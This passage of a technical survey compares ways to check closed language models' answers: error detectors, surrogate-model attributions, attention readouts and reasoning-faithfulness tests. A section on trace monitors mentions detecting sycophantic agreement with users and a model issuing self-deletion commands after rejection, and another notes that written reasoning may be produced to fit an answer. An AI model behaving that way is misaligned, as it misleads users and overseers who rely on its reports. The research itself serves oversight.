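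The positive result is also limited, because it assumes that every possible error eventually appears with a correct label, which no annotated collection can provide. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong. Their theorem is a good reason to collect errors as well as correct answers, but it does not show that a source check must fail without labelled errors.

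### Follow-up questions to a closed model

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use labels to interpret what a closed model returns about its own answer. Their method, QueRE, asks the model about 50 follow-up questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. For each question qⱼ, the method records

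zⱼ = P(yes | x, a, qⱼ)

where x is the original question and a is the answer. It adds the model's confidence before and after answering, and for questions with fixed options the probability of each option. A linear classifier trained on labels of correctness then combines all these numbers.

Without labels, a checker would not know how to interpret the responses to most of the questions. A "yes" to the question about bias might be associated with right answers, with wrong ones or with neither. Training on labels determines whether a "yes" to each question counts for or against an answer being right, and how much.

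The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct. The third column uses only the model's confidence after answering.

| Task | Closed model | Confidence alone | Semantic entropy | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | GPT-3.5 | 0.453 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.547 | 0.555 | 0.732 |
| CodeContests (programming) | GPT-3.5 | 0.424 | 0.535 | 0.680 |
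| CodeContests (programming) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.522 | 0.560 | 0.792 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 0.669 | 0.706 | 0.676 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.678 |
| SQuAD | GPT-3.5 | 0.539 | 0.529 | 0.690 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o-mini | 0.590 | 0.525 | 0.711 |

QueRE did clearly better than the confidence question alone in mathematics, programming and SQuAD. On Natural Questions, QueRE's other questions and its training added almost nothing. Repeated sampling was slightly better than QueRE for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions (0.696) and SQuAD (0.720).

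A classifier trained with labels still performs poorly if its input signals are uninformative. Sam and colleagues also trained a classifier on the five highest token probabilities that the interface returned, and in mathematics it scored only 0.564 for GPT-3.5 and 0.546 for GPT-4o-mini.

QueRE needs the probability of "yes", which many closed models no longer return. A checker can estimate it by asking each question several times and counting the "yes" answers. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02, but the test drew its samples from probabilities that the interface had already returned. Asking 50 questions ten times each would also take 500 requests for every answer checked. The service could instead put the questions to a surrogate, which would return exact probabilities, but Sam and colleagues did not test this.

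### Reading reasoning traces with and without labels

QueRE combines labels with new signals, so its results do not isolate the value of the labels. A 2026 comparison by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues comes closer to doing so, because one of its trained classifiers received the same text as an ordinary prompted judge.

The comparison covers nine tasks about reasoning traces. In one, the detector must predict from part of a Qwen3-32B trace whether the reasoning will end within the next 100 tokens. In another, it must determine whether the model agreed with a user only because the user had stated an opinion. Many of the labels came from running the model repeatedly, for instance by continuing the same partial trace 50 times. These labels require computing time instead of annotators' time. A method called Sightline also takes its labels from model outputs, in its case the surrogate's own.

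Ivanova and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the trace. They also trained a classifier on word frequencies alone, weighted by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are common in one trace but rare in others. As an alternative without training, they used GPT-5.2 to monitor the trace, giving it either no examples (zero-shot) or a few labelled ones (few-shot).

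The main measure is the share of positive cases a method identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it identifies. Guessing gives 0.25. A method that puts every case in one class gets 0, even if its scores rank the cases fairly well.

Trained methods beat the monitors on six of the nine tasks. On data from a new distribution, every trained method, including the word-frequency classifier, also had a higher average over the seven main tasks than any monitor. Ivanova and colleagues warn against reading much into the averages because they cover only seven tasks.

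The word-frequency classifier has no access to hidden states and captures far less about language than GPT-5.2, so its advantage most likely comes from labels. Some of the probes' advantage probably does too.

The labels helped in different ways on different tasks. When the task was to predict the end of the reasoning, every probe had an AUC above 0.90 on the new distribution. Half of the cases were positive, but on this distribution the monitors that gave confidence scores classified 93% as positive. The few-shot monitor that gave only a verdict classified every case as positive, despite its examples. These monitors had the wrong threshold and also ranked the cases poorly, with AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.62 even on familiar data.

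The probes and the confidence monitors had similar AUCs on another task, which was to predict when Gemma 3 27B would issue a command to delete itself after a user had repeatedly rejected its answers. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the gap in the main measure to poor thresholds, which they had tuned on only 32 or 52 labelled cases.

Methods that used labels from one setting sometimes failed in another. A linear probe scored 0.809 and a few-shot monitor 0.825 at detecting agreement with a user's opinion on moral dilemmas. When the question was instead whether a comment was sarcastic, both fell to about chance. Their AUCs fell less, so much of the loss came from thresholds that no longer fitted. When the task was to predict how confident the model would later say it was, probes and methods based on word frequencies scored highest on data like their training data but almost zero on new data.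 The monitors' scores fell less.

The probes used the hidden states of the model that wrote the trace, so none of this tests a surrogate. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models. Ivanova and colleagues do not claim that every monitor would fail where theirs did.

### Labels from another task

A service without labels of its own might use a detector trained on a public collection such as RAGTruth. But Dubanowska and colleagues found that scores on RAGTruth can overstate how well a detector works, and that detectors trained on it often fail on other data.

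In RAGTruth, 86% of Llama-2-7B's descriptions of structured data contain unsupported content, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that ignores what the text claims and labels every description unfaithful and everything else faithful. On Llama-2-7B's responses, the rule had an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of ReDeEP. A probe on the model's hidden states could identify the descriptions perfectly, so a trained detector could easily learn the same rule.

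The token version of ReDeEP scored 0.732 overall but much lower within each kind of task. It scored 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on descriptions, so its assumed direction was wrong for descriptions.

The rule works even better on GPT-4's answers, with an AUC of 0.776. On what appear to be the same 450 answers, *Grounding Probes* reports 0.767 for LettuceDetect-large and 0.811 for its 14B probe, so the probe beats a rule that ignores the content by only 0.035. The probe scored 0.838 on summaries alone, so it does more than recognise the task. But that figure pools six generators with very different error rates, and part of the score may come from recognising the generator.

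Dubanowska and colleagues tested transfer by training detectors on RAGTruth and running them on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage. The table gives the AUC with Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained and tested on SQuAD | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 |
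| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 |

Detectors trained on RAGTruth dropped to chance on SQuAD, although the transfer should have been fairly easy because SQuAD resembles the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Detectors trained on SQuAD itself did better, so its examples contain a usable signal. People labelled RAGTruth and another language model labelled SQuAD, which may explain some of the drop.

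Methods that need no training can also depend on labels. ReDeEP, for example, has settings that users tune on labelled data. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested it on the Dolly dataset with Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.622 with settings tuned for Dolly but 0.501 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

The paper's conclusion that every method performs no better than random on new data is slightly too strong. In its tests of transfer between RAGTruth tasks, a random forest on Llama-3-8B scored 0.634 on answers to questions after training on descriptions, compared with 0.739 after training on answers. But most other transfers scored close to 0.5.

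Sam and colleagues found the same weakness in hidden states but much better transfer for follow-up questions. Their test used Llama-3-70B.

| Tested on | Trained on | Hidden states | QueRE | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 0.712 | 0.953 | 0.798 |
| Natural Questions | SQuAD | 0.490 | 0.896 | 0.798 |
| SQuAD | SQuAD | 0.707 | 0.894 | 0.782 |
| SQuAD | Natural Questions | 0.497 | 0.793 | 0.782 |

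QueRE has only about 50 inputs, each with a similar meaning on both tasks, while a classifier of hidden states has thousands and can use them to fit a pattern specific to one dataset. Even so, labels from the other task helped little in one direction. QueRE trained on Natural Questions scored only 0.011 higher on SQuAD than the confidence question alone. Sam and colleagues did not run this test on closed models, where QueRE's scores on the same two datasets were much lower.

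*Mycelium* describes a general trade-off in which more supervision often raises a detector's accuracy on familiar data but makes it work less well on other data, including data whose annotators defined errors differently. A museum service can still start with a classifier trained on borrowed labels if it tests the classifier on its own answers. If 5% of its answers are unfaithful, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten unfaithful ones. That is enough to reveal that a detector's scores are reversed or its threshold is badly misplaced, but not to measure its accuracy closely. If the detector catches eight of the ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%.

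## What a surrogate can and cannot show about the closed model's own reasoning

The museum service can use labels for its own answers to measure how well a detector judges source faithfulness, but those labels don't record why the closed model gave an answer. A manager may want to know whether the assistant took "4.15 pm" from the notice or remembered it from training, because a remembered time could stay the same after the museum changes its hours.

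A surrogate can help check whether an answer is faithful to its source, because that depends only on the two texts. It cannot show how the closed model produced the answer, because it never ran that model's computation. Suppose two closed models are given the same notice and both return "Last admission is at 4.15 pm, according to the notice." One copied the time from the notice, and the other reproduced it from training. The surrogate receives the same text in both cases, so its hidden states, its attention and every score based on them are also the same. Any verdict the checker bases on them about the explanation will therefore be wrong for one of the two models.

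More information about the closed model could settle how it reasons, and the checker can get some by querying it again with a changed prompt. A cheaper option is to study the surrogate and assume that the closed model works the same way. Chlenski and colleagues measured how far that assumption holds.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Their main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 questions about short passages, which the models had to answer with "true" or "false". For each prompt x they computed the log-odds ℓ(x), the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". They then deleted each sentence i of the prompt in turn and recorded the change, which they call the attribution:

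Δℓᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

Suppose the question is whether a visitor can still enter the museum at 4.20 pm, and the log-odds are −3.0, a fairly confident "false". Deleting the sentence about last admission raises them to +0.5, so that sentence has an attribution of −3.5 and pushed the answer strongly towards "false". If deleting the sentence about children changes the log-odds only to −2.9, its attribution is −0.1 and it had little effect on the answer.

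In an open model, the attribution can also be split into parts:

Δℓᵢ = ‖Δzᵢ‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δzᵢ, v)

Here Δzᵢ is the change in the last hidden state, and v is the difference between the model's vectors for "true" and "false". A deletion can move the hidden state a long way without affecting the answer if the movement is at right angles to v.

The comparison covered eleven models. The researchers ran five open models themselves (Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5) and reached the other six through interfaces that return log-probabilities. They treated all six as closed, although three were Llama models with public weights. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

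The table gives the median r² over pairs of models, where r² is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight line fitted to the other's explains. The last three rows report tests of whether one model's internals predict another's attributions.

| What the two models have in common | Open to open | Open to closed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (log-odds) | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Attributions | 0.399 | 0.404 |
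| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 | – |
| Size of the change in hidden state | 0.843 | – |
| Direction of the change relative to v | 0.201 | – |
| Attention, predicting the other's attributions | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Size of the change, predicting the size of the other's attributions | 0.065 | 0.112 |
| Direction of the change, predicting the other's attributions | 0.254 | 0.267 |

An open model's attributions explain about 40% of the variation in a closed model's, though the figure ranges from 3.1% to 55.5% depending on the pair of models. Random variation in the closed models' output accounts for almost none of the shortfall. The researchers ran every model five more times and found that a perfect surrogate for GPT-4o could still have explained 95.3% of the variation.

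Part of the 0.404 agreement shows little about how the models use evidence. The deleted sentences included the question itself, and both models naturally move away from their answers without it. To measure this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts with the same right answer and the same answers from the two models. Across all pairs of models, the shuffled attributions still agreed at 0.175. On passage sentences alone, they agreed at only 0.017, while the real attributions from open to closed models agreed at 0.365. The 0.365 figure is more relevant than 0.404 for a museum service that wants to know which sentence of a notice mattered.

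Agreement was much lower for finer changes. When the researchers deleted single words, the median agreement from open to closed models fell to 0.130. In another experiment, they reworded the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a question, for a task of judging whether one text follows from another. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company, agreed closely in their predictions under the new instructions (0.840) but agreed little in how the rewording shifted those predictions (0.095).

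### Agreement on the answer and agreement on the reason

Chlenski and colleagues summarize their main result as showing that models that agree on the answer often disagree on why. The contrast between 0.669 and 0.404 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose two models both give log-odds of about +6 to every true statement and −6 to every false one, varying independently around those values with a standard deviation of 1. Their r² over all statements is about 0.95, even though their log-odds are uncorrelated within the true statements and within the false ones. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for almost the same prompt, so their agreement is not inflated in this way.

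The researchers checked for the effect by splitting the questions according to the right answer. These are the medians from open to closed models:

| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Right answer "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Right answer "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.150 | 0.489 |

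Among questions with the same right answer, most of the gap between prediction agreement and attribution agreement disappears. When both models also answer correctly, their attributions agree far better than their predictions do. Part of this reversal comes from selecting questions on which both log-odds have the same sign, which narrows their range and so usually lowers their correlation. This makes the two columns hard to compare, but the attribution column can be interpreted on its own. It shows that a surrogate explains about half of the variation in a closed model's attributions when both models are right, and less otherwise.

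Agreement on predictions is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs of models, the rankings by prediction agreement and by attribution agreement had a correlation of 0.94.

### Attention and the sentences that matter

The near-zero result for attention also needs some qualification, because attention weights are never negative and so could hardly predict whether an attribution points towards "true" or "false". Chlenski and colleagues therefore also compared attention with the size of the attributions. On passage sentences, the average attention of an open model explained 0.136 of the variation in how much each sentence mattered to another model, or 0.114 after they allowed for sentence length. The size of the change in the open model's hidden state explained more of the variation, 0.425, or 0.398 with the same allowance.

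Attention is also the signal on which open models agree most closely, at 0.904. Even when several open models attend to the same sentence, these results give little support for concluding that the closed model relied on it too. However, the results are for attention averaged over all heads and layers, and averaging may hide a few informative heads.

### Questions on which the surrogate is a better guide

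Agreement between the surrogate and the closed model varies widely across questions, and the surrogate's own attributions partly show where it is higher. For each question, Chlenski and colleagues measured how strongly the surrogate's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage, which they called support. In the third of questions with the highest support, Qwen 2.5-14B and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. On the high-support questions, picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance.

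The pattern held for all six closed models, with 76% to 86% agreement at high support and 43% to 53% elsewhere. With Llama 3.1-8B as the surrogate, the ranges were 70% to 84% and 42% to 48%. The surrogate's confidence did not predict agreement the way support did, and Qwen matched the closed models slightly less often on the questions where it was most confident.

Deleting sentences to trace an answer works mainly when the passage states the answer outright. The surrogate answered "true" to between 82% and 86% of the high-support questions. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, and deletion cannot trace an answer to a missing sentence. For example, a museum notice that gives the opening days as "Tuesday to Sunday" never mentions Monday, so a model asked whether the museum opens on Mondays has to infer the answer from those days.

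A more serious limit is that the surrogate may not share the closed model's errors, which are what a checker most wants to explain. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two had the same top sentence on 66% to 80% of the high-support questions. When Qwen answered correctly instead, the figure fell to 40–49%, no better than on low-support questions. If the museum's assistant mistakes closing time for last admission and the surrogate does not, a checker can learn little from the surrogate's attributions about how the mistake arose.

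All of these measurements need answers from a short fixed list. The researchers also tested tasks with two, three and four options. Across all the tests, predictions agreed better than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. They did not test free text, which is what the museum's assistant writes, and they note that it would require new ways of scoring. Even with two options, an answer was sometimes missing, because the interfaces returned only the 19 most probable tokens and the other answer could drop off the list when a model was almost certain. The researchers left such cases out of the main results, which excluded a median of 25% of the deletions for pairs involving GPT-4.1.

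A sentence's attribution is also only a partial explanation, because it measures how the output changes when the input changes, and many different computations could produce the same effect.

### Explanations borrowed after screening

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, are more optimistic about borrowed explanations. They used two established methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which delete many random combinations of words from a prompt, record the model's answer each time, and fit a simple model that predicts the answer from the remaining words. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. With 1,000 variations per prompt, explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 questions takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100. They propose querying a small open model instead and using the resulting explanation for GPT-4o.

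They score an explanation by its fidelity. If f is the closed model and g is the simple model fitted to the surrogate's answers, fidelity is the share of altered prompts z for which

g(z) = f(z)

The method screens a surrogate in two steps before using its explanations. The first step compares the surrogate's explanations with the closed model's own on up to 50 prompts from the task, and tests statistically whether the surrogate's are at least 90% as faithful. The second step checks, for each new prompt, that the two models give the same answer. If they don't, the method uses a paid explanation from the closed model instead.

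Their headline figure of over 90% fidelity is relative to the closed model's own explanations. It does not mean that a borrowed explanation predicts over 90% of the closed model's answers. On high-school chemistry questions, with Qwen 2.5-7B standing in for GPT-4o, LIME gave these results:

| Explanation of GPT-4o's answers | Fidelity | Share of GPT-4o's own |
|---|---|---|
| From Qwen, all questions | 58.6% | 73% |
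| From Qwen, only where the answers agree | 73.4% | 91% |
| From GPT-4o itself, all questions | 80.4% | 100% |

Screening clearly matters. But the 91% compares different sets of questions, and it will be too high if the questions on which the models agree are also easier to explain. (The screening test itself avoids this problem, because it compares both explanations on the same prompts.)

An explanation can also have high fidelity even if the surrogate and GPT-4o reach their answers for different reasons. Suppose GPT-4o keeps its original answer in 70% of the altered prompts. An explanation that always predicts the original answer then has a fidelity of 70%, though it contains no information about which words mattered. After screening, the surrogate and GPT-4o share the original answer, so an explanation taken from the surrogate can correctly predict many of the cases where GPT-4o keeps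 that answer. This may account for some of the rise from 58.6% to 73.4%.

The practical tests are better evidence, because they depend on which parts of the prompt an explanation picks out. In one, Liu and colleagues removed the least important worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts until its performance fell below 90% of the original. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 45.9% of the examples at random, 55.4% using borrowed explanations and 60.5% using GPT-4o's own explanations. They report that the borrowed explanations achieved 91.3% of the performance of GPT-4o's own. The borrowed explanations' gain over random removal, which needs no explanation, was about two-thirds of the gain from GPT-4o's own.

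Borrowed explanations came closer to GPT-4o's own in a second test, where the researchers added misleading examples to the prompt and then removed every example that the explanation gave a negative weight. On a set of film-review sentences, GPT-4o's accuracy recovered to 94.0% with borrowed explanations and 94.2% with its own, compared with 87.1% when examples were removed at random. A misleading example probably harms most models, so this task requires less similarity between models than explaining a particular answer would.

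Borrowing a surrogate's explanations cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by 90.5% on average, but the savings come from prompts on which the models agree. If the museum's assistant answers "4.30 pm" and the surrogate answers "4.15 pm", screening rejects the surrogate's explanation and the service has to query the closed model. This is the right outcome because Qwen's attributions poorly matched those of closed models whose errors it did not share.

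### Reading attention to find which inputs an answer used

The most favourable result for surrogates comes from software security. A program often builds its prompt by inserting values, such as a question or a retrieved page, into a template, and a security check may depend on which of those values the output used. In the museum's case, the values might be the notice and the visitor's name, and the answer "4.15 pm" uses only the notice.

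*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to score each value in the prompt. A model processes the finished prompt and output by teacher forcing. For each attention head, the method sums the attention to a value from each position that predicts the output. It then records the mean and maximum of these sums across positions, and the value's share of all attention to the prompt. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so there are 3,456 numbers per value. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples turns them into a score, called the readout.

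Four small open models each served in turn as the generator and as the surrogate. Each surrogate used a readout trained on its own outputs, so the method needed no labels from the generator. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for used and unused values, in per cent. Marking every value as used would score about 47.

| Surrogate | Qwen3-8B's outputs | Granite's outputs | Gemma's outputs | Nemotron's outputs |
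|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 85.2 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.7 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 81.1 |

In the twelve pairs where the surrogate and generator were different models, the surrogate scored between 4.2 points below and 3.2 points above what the generator scored on its own output. On average, the surrogate scored only 0.4 points lower. The other three models all scored higher on Nemotron's outputs than Nemotron did.

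That last result makes sense given how the labels were made. Xu and colleagues count a value as used if the output visibly reflects it, and three language models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1) judged this from the prompt and the output. If the closed model had remembered "4.15 pm" from training and ignored the notice, its answer would still match the notice, and the labellers would most likely mark the notice as used. The test measures a relation between visible texts, much as source faithfulness does, rather than what happened inside Nemotron, so a surrogate has no built-in disadvantage.

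One part of the study does provide evidence about the generator's computation. The researchers planted a unique name, number or web address in a prompt, so any output containing it must have copied it from the prompt. Their method found all 476 such cases. But each model read its own output in this test, and copying a unique string is the easiest kind of use to detect.

### Whether training explains the success of attention

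Attention predicted almost nothing about the direction of attributions in one study and produced the best results in the other. Xu and colleagues give a reason why raw attention can mislead. For a single head, they prove that a small change at position s can alter the head's output at position t by at most

aₜₛ · cₜₛ

times the size of the change. Here aₜₛ is the attention weight from t to s, and cₜₛ depends on the head's weights and the current vectors. Where a head pays no attention, a small change therefore has no effect through that head. The reverse does not hold. A head may attend strongly to a value and pass nothing on, or a second head may cancel its contribution. The training examples teach the readout which heads' attention goes with actual use.

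(The proof also covers only the model that does the reading. When a surrogate processes a closed model's output, the bound limits what can flow through the surrogate and implies nothing about the closed model.)

Comparisons with other attention methods suggest that training and separate heads both matter:

| Method | Score over the four models |
|---|---|
| AttnTrace, attention scores without a trained readout | 65.2–70.3 |
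| AT2, head weights trained to predict the effect of removing text | 71.3–75.9 |
| AT2, refitted to the labels of visible use | 75.8–81.0 |
| Full method of Xu and colleagues | 81.1–86.7 |

Averaging the heads within each layer lowered the full method's score by 6.6 to 13.7 points. Training alone was not enough, since a probe trained on hidden states with the same labels scored only 70.0 to 72.1.

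A trained readout therefore explains much of the success, but not all of the contrast with the results on BoolQ. Chlenski and colleagues averaged attention over heads without any training, and they also used it to predict something different, another model's response to a deletion. Separating the two explanations would require training a readout on a surrogate's individual heads to predict a closed model's attributions, which neither study did.

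### What each study counts as truth

The three studies appear to disagree about how much a surrogate can reveal, but they tested it against different standards.

| Study | What counts as truth | Could it tell a copied "4.15 pm" from a remembered one? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlenski and colleagues | Change in the closed model's log-odds after a deletion | Often |
| Liu and colleagues | The closed model's answers to altered prompts | Often |
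| Xu and colleagues | Labellers' judgment of visible use | No |

Results on the last standard are not evidence that a surrogate shares the closed model's reasons. Deletion is also an imperfect standard. Suppose the museum's assistant received both the notice and a leaflet with the same admission time. Deleting either one would leave the answer unchanged, so both would seem irrelevant, although the model must have taken the time from at least one of them unless it remembered it. When Xu and colleagues added two more copies of a value to the prompt, the AUROC of a deletion test fell from 93–97% to 54–69%, while that of their own method stayed at 99% or above.

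They also show that deletion can miss a decisive input when the model is confident with and without it, because the output's probability then barely changes. This problem affects the log-odds on BoolQ less. If the probability of "true" rises from 0.999 to 0.99999, its logarithm rises by only 0.001, but the log-odds rise by 4.6.

### Reasoning that the closed model writes out

Some closed models return their reasoning, or a summary of it. Asked about a visitor who hopes to arrive at 4.20 pm, such a model might write: "The notice gives 4.15 pm as last admission. She arrives at 4.20 pm. She is five minutes late." A surrogate can check whether each step follows from the notice and the steps before it. This is a useful test of the argument, but the closed model may have reached its answer some other way and written the steps to fit.

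A probe on the surrogate does not solve this. By the last sentence, the surrogate has processed "4.15" and "4.20", so a probe may well recover both times from its hidden states just because they are in the text. Full access to the generator leaves the same ambiguity, because each step it writes becomes part of its input for the next. A probe that recovers a step afterwards cannot distinguish whether the generator worked it out or merely read it back. Recovering "five minutes late" before the generator has written it would be better evidence, and showing that altering that part of the hidden state changes the answer would be better still. Both tests require the generator's own hidden states.

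A checker who cannot inspect the closed model can still try editing its written reasoning. The checker could change "4.15" to "4.45" and let the model continue. If the answer is still "too late", the written step probably did not determine it. This test requires the closed model to write the continuation, but its interface may not allow edits to its reasoning. An open surrogate can always continue the edited text, but its continuation shows only whether the surrogate's answer depends on the step.

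Even tests on the closed model itself have a limit. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs fit together, which they call self-consistency, rather than whether its explanations are faithful to its inner workings. A model that says it relied on the notice, and whose answer changes with the notice, is consistent, but several different computations could produce that consistency. Their finer measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, but they class it as a measure of self-consistency too.

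Arguably, consistency is often what a user needs. The museum's manager wants to know whether the assistant's answers will follow the notice when the hours change, and can test this directly without any theory of the model's internals. Such tests are informative about the changes tested and others much like them, but they are less useful to an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden influence that no test has triggered. A true explanation can also fail a deletion test when another document repeats the same fact, so an inconsistent result does not prove that the explanation is false.

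The museum service can run such a test with only text access. It changes the last admission time to 3.50 pm in a copy of the notice, removes any other document that gives the time, and asks the closed model the same question again. An assistant that still answers "4.15 pm" did not follow the notice, regardless of its explanation. A surrogate can help the service choose which sentences to change first, especially when the surrogate's own answer depends on one of them.
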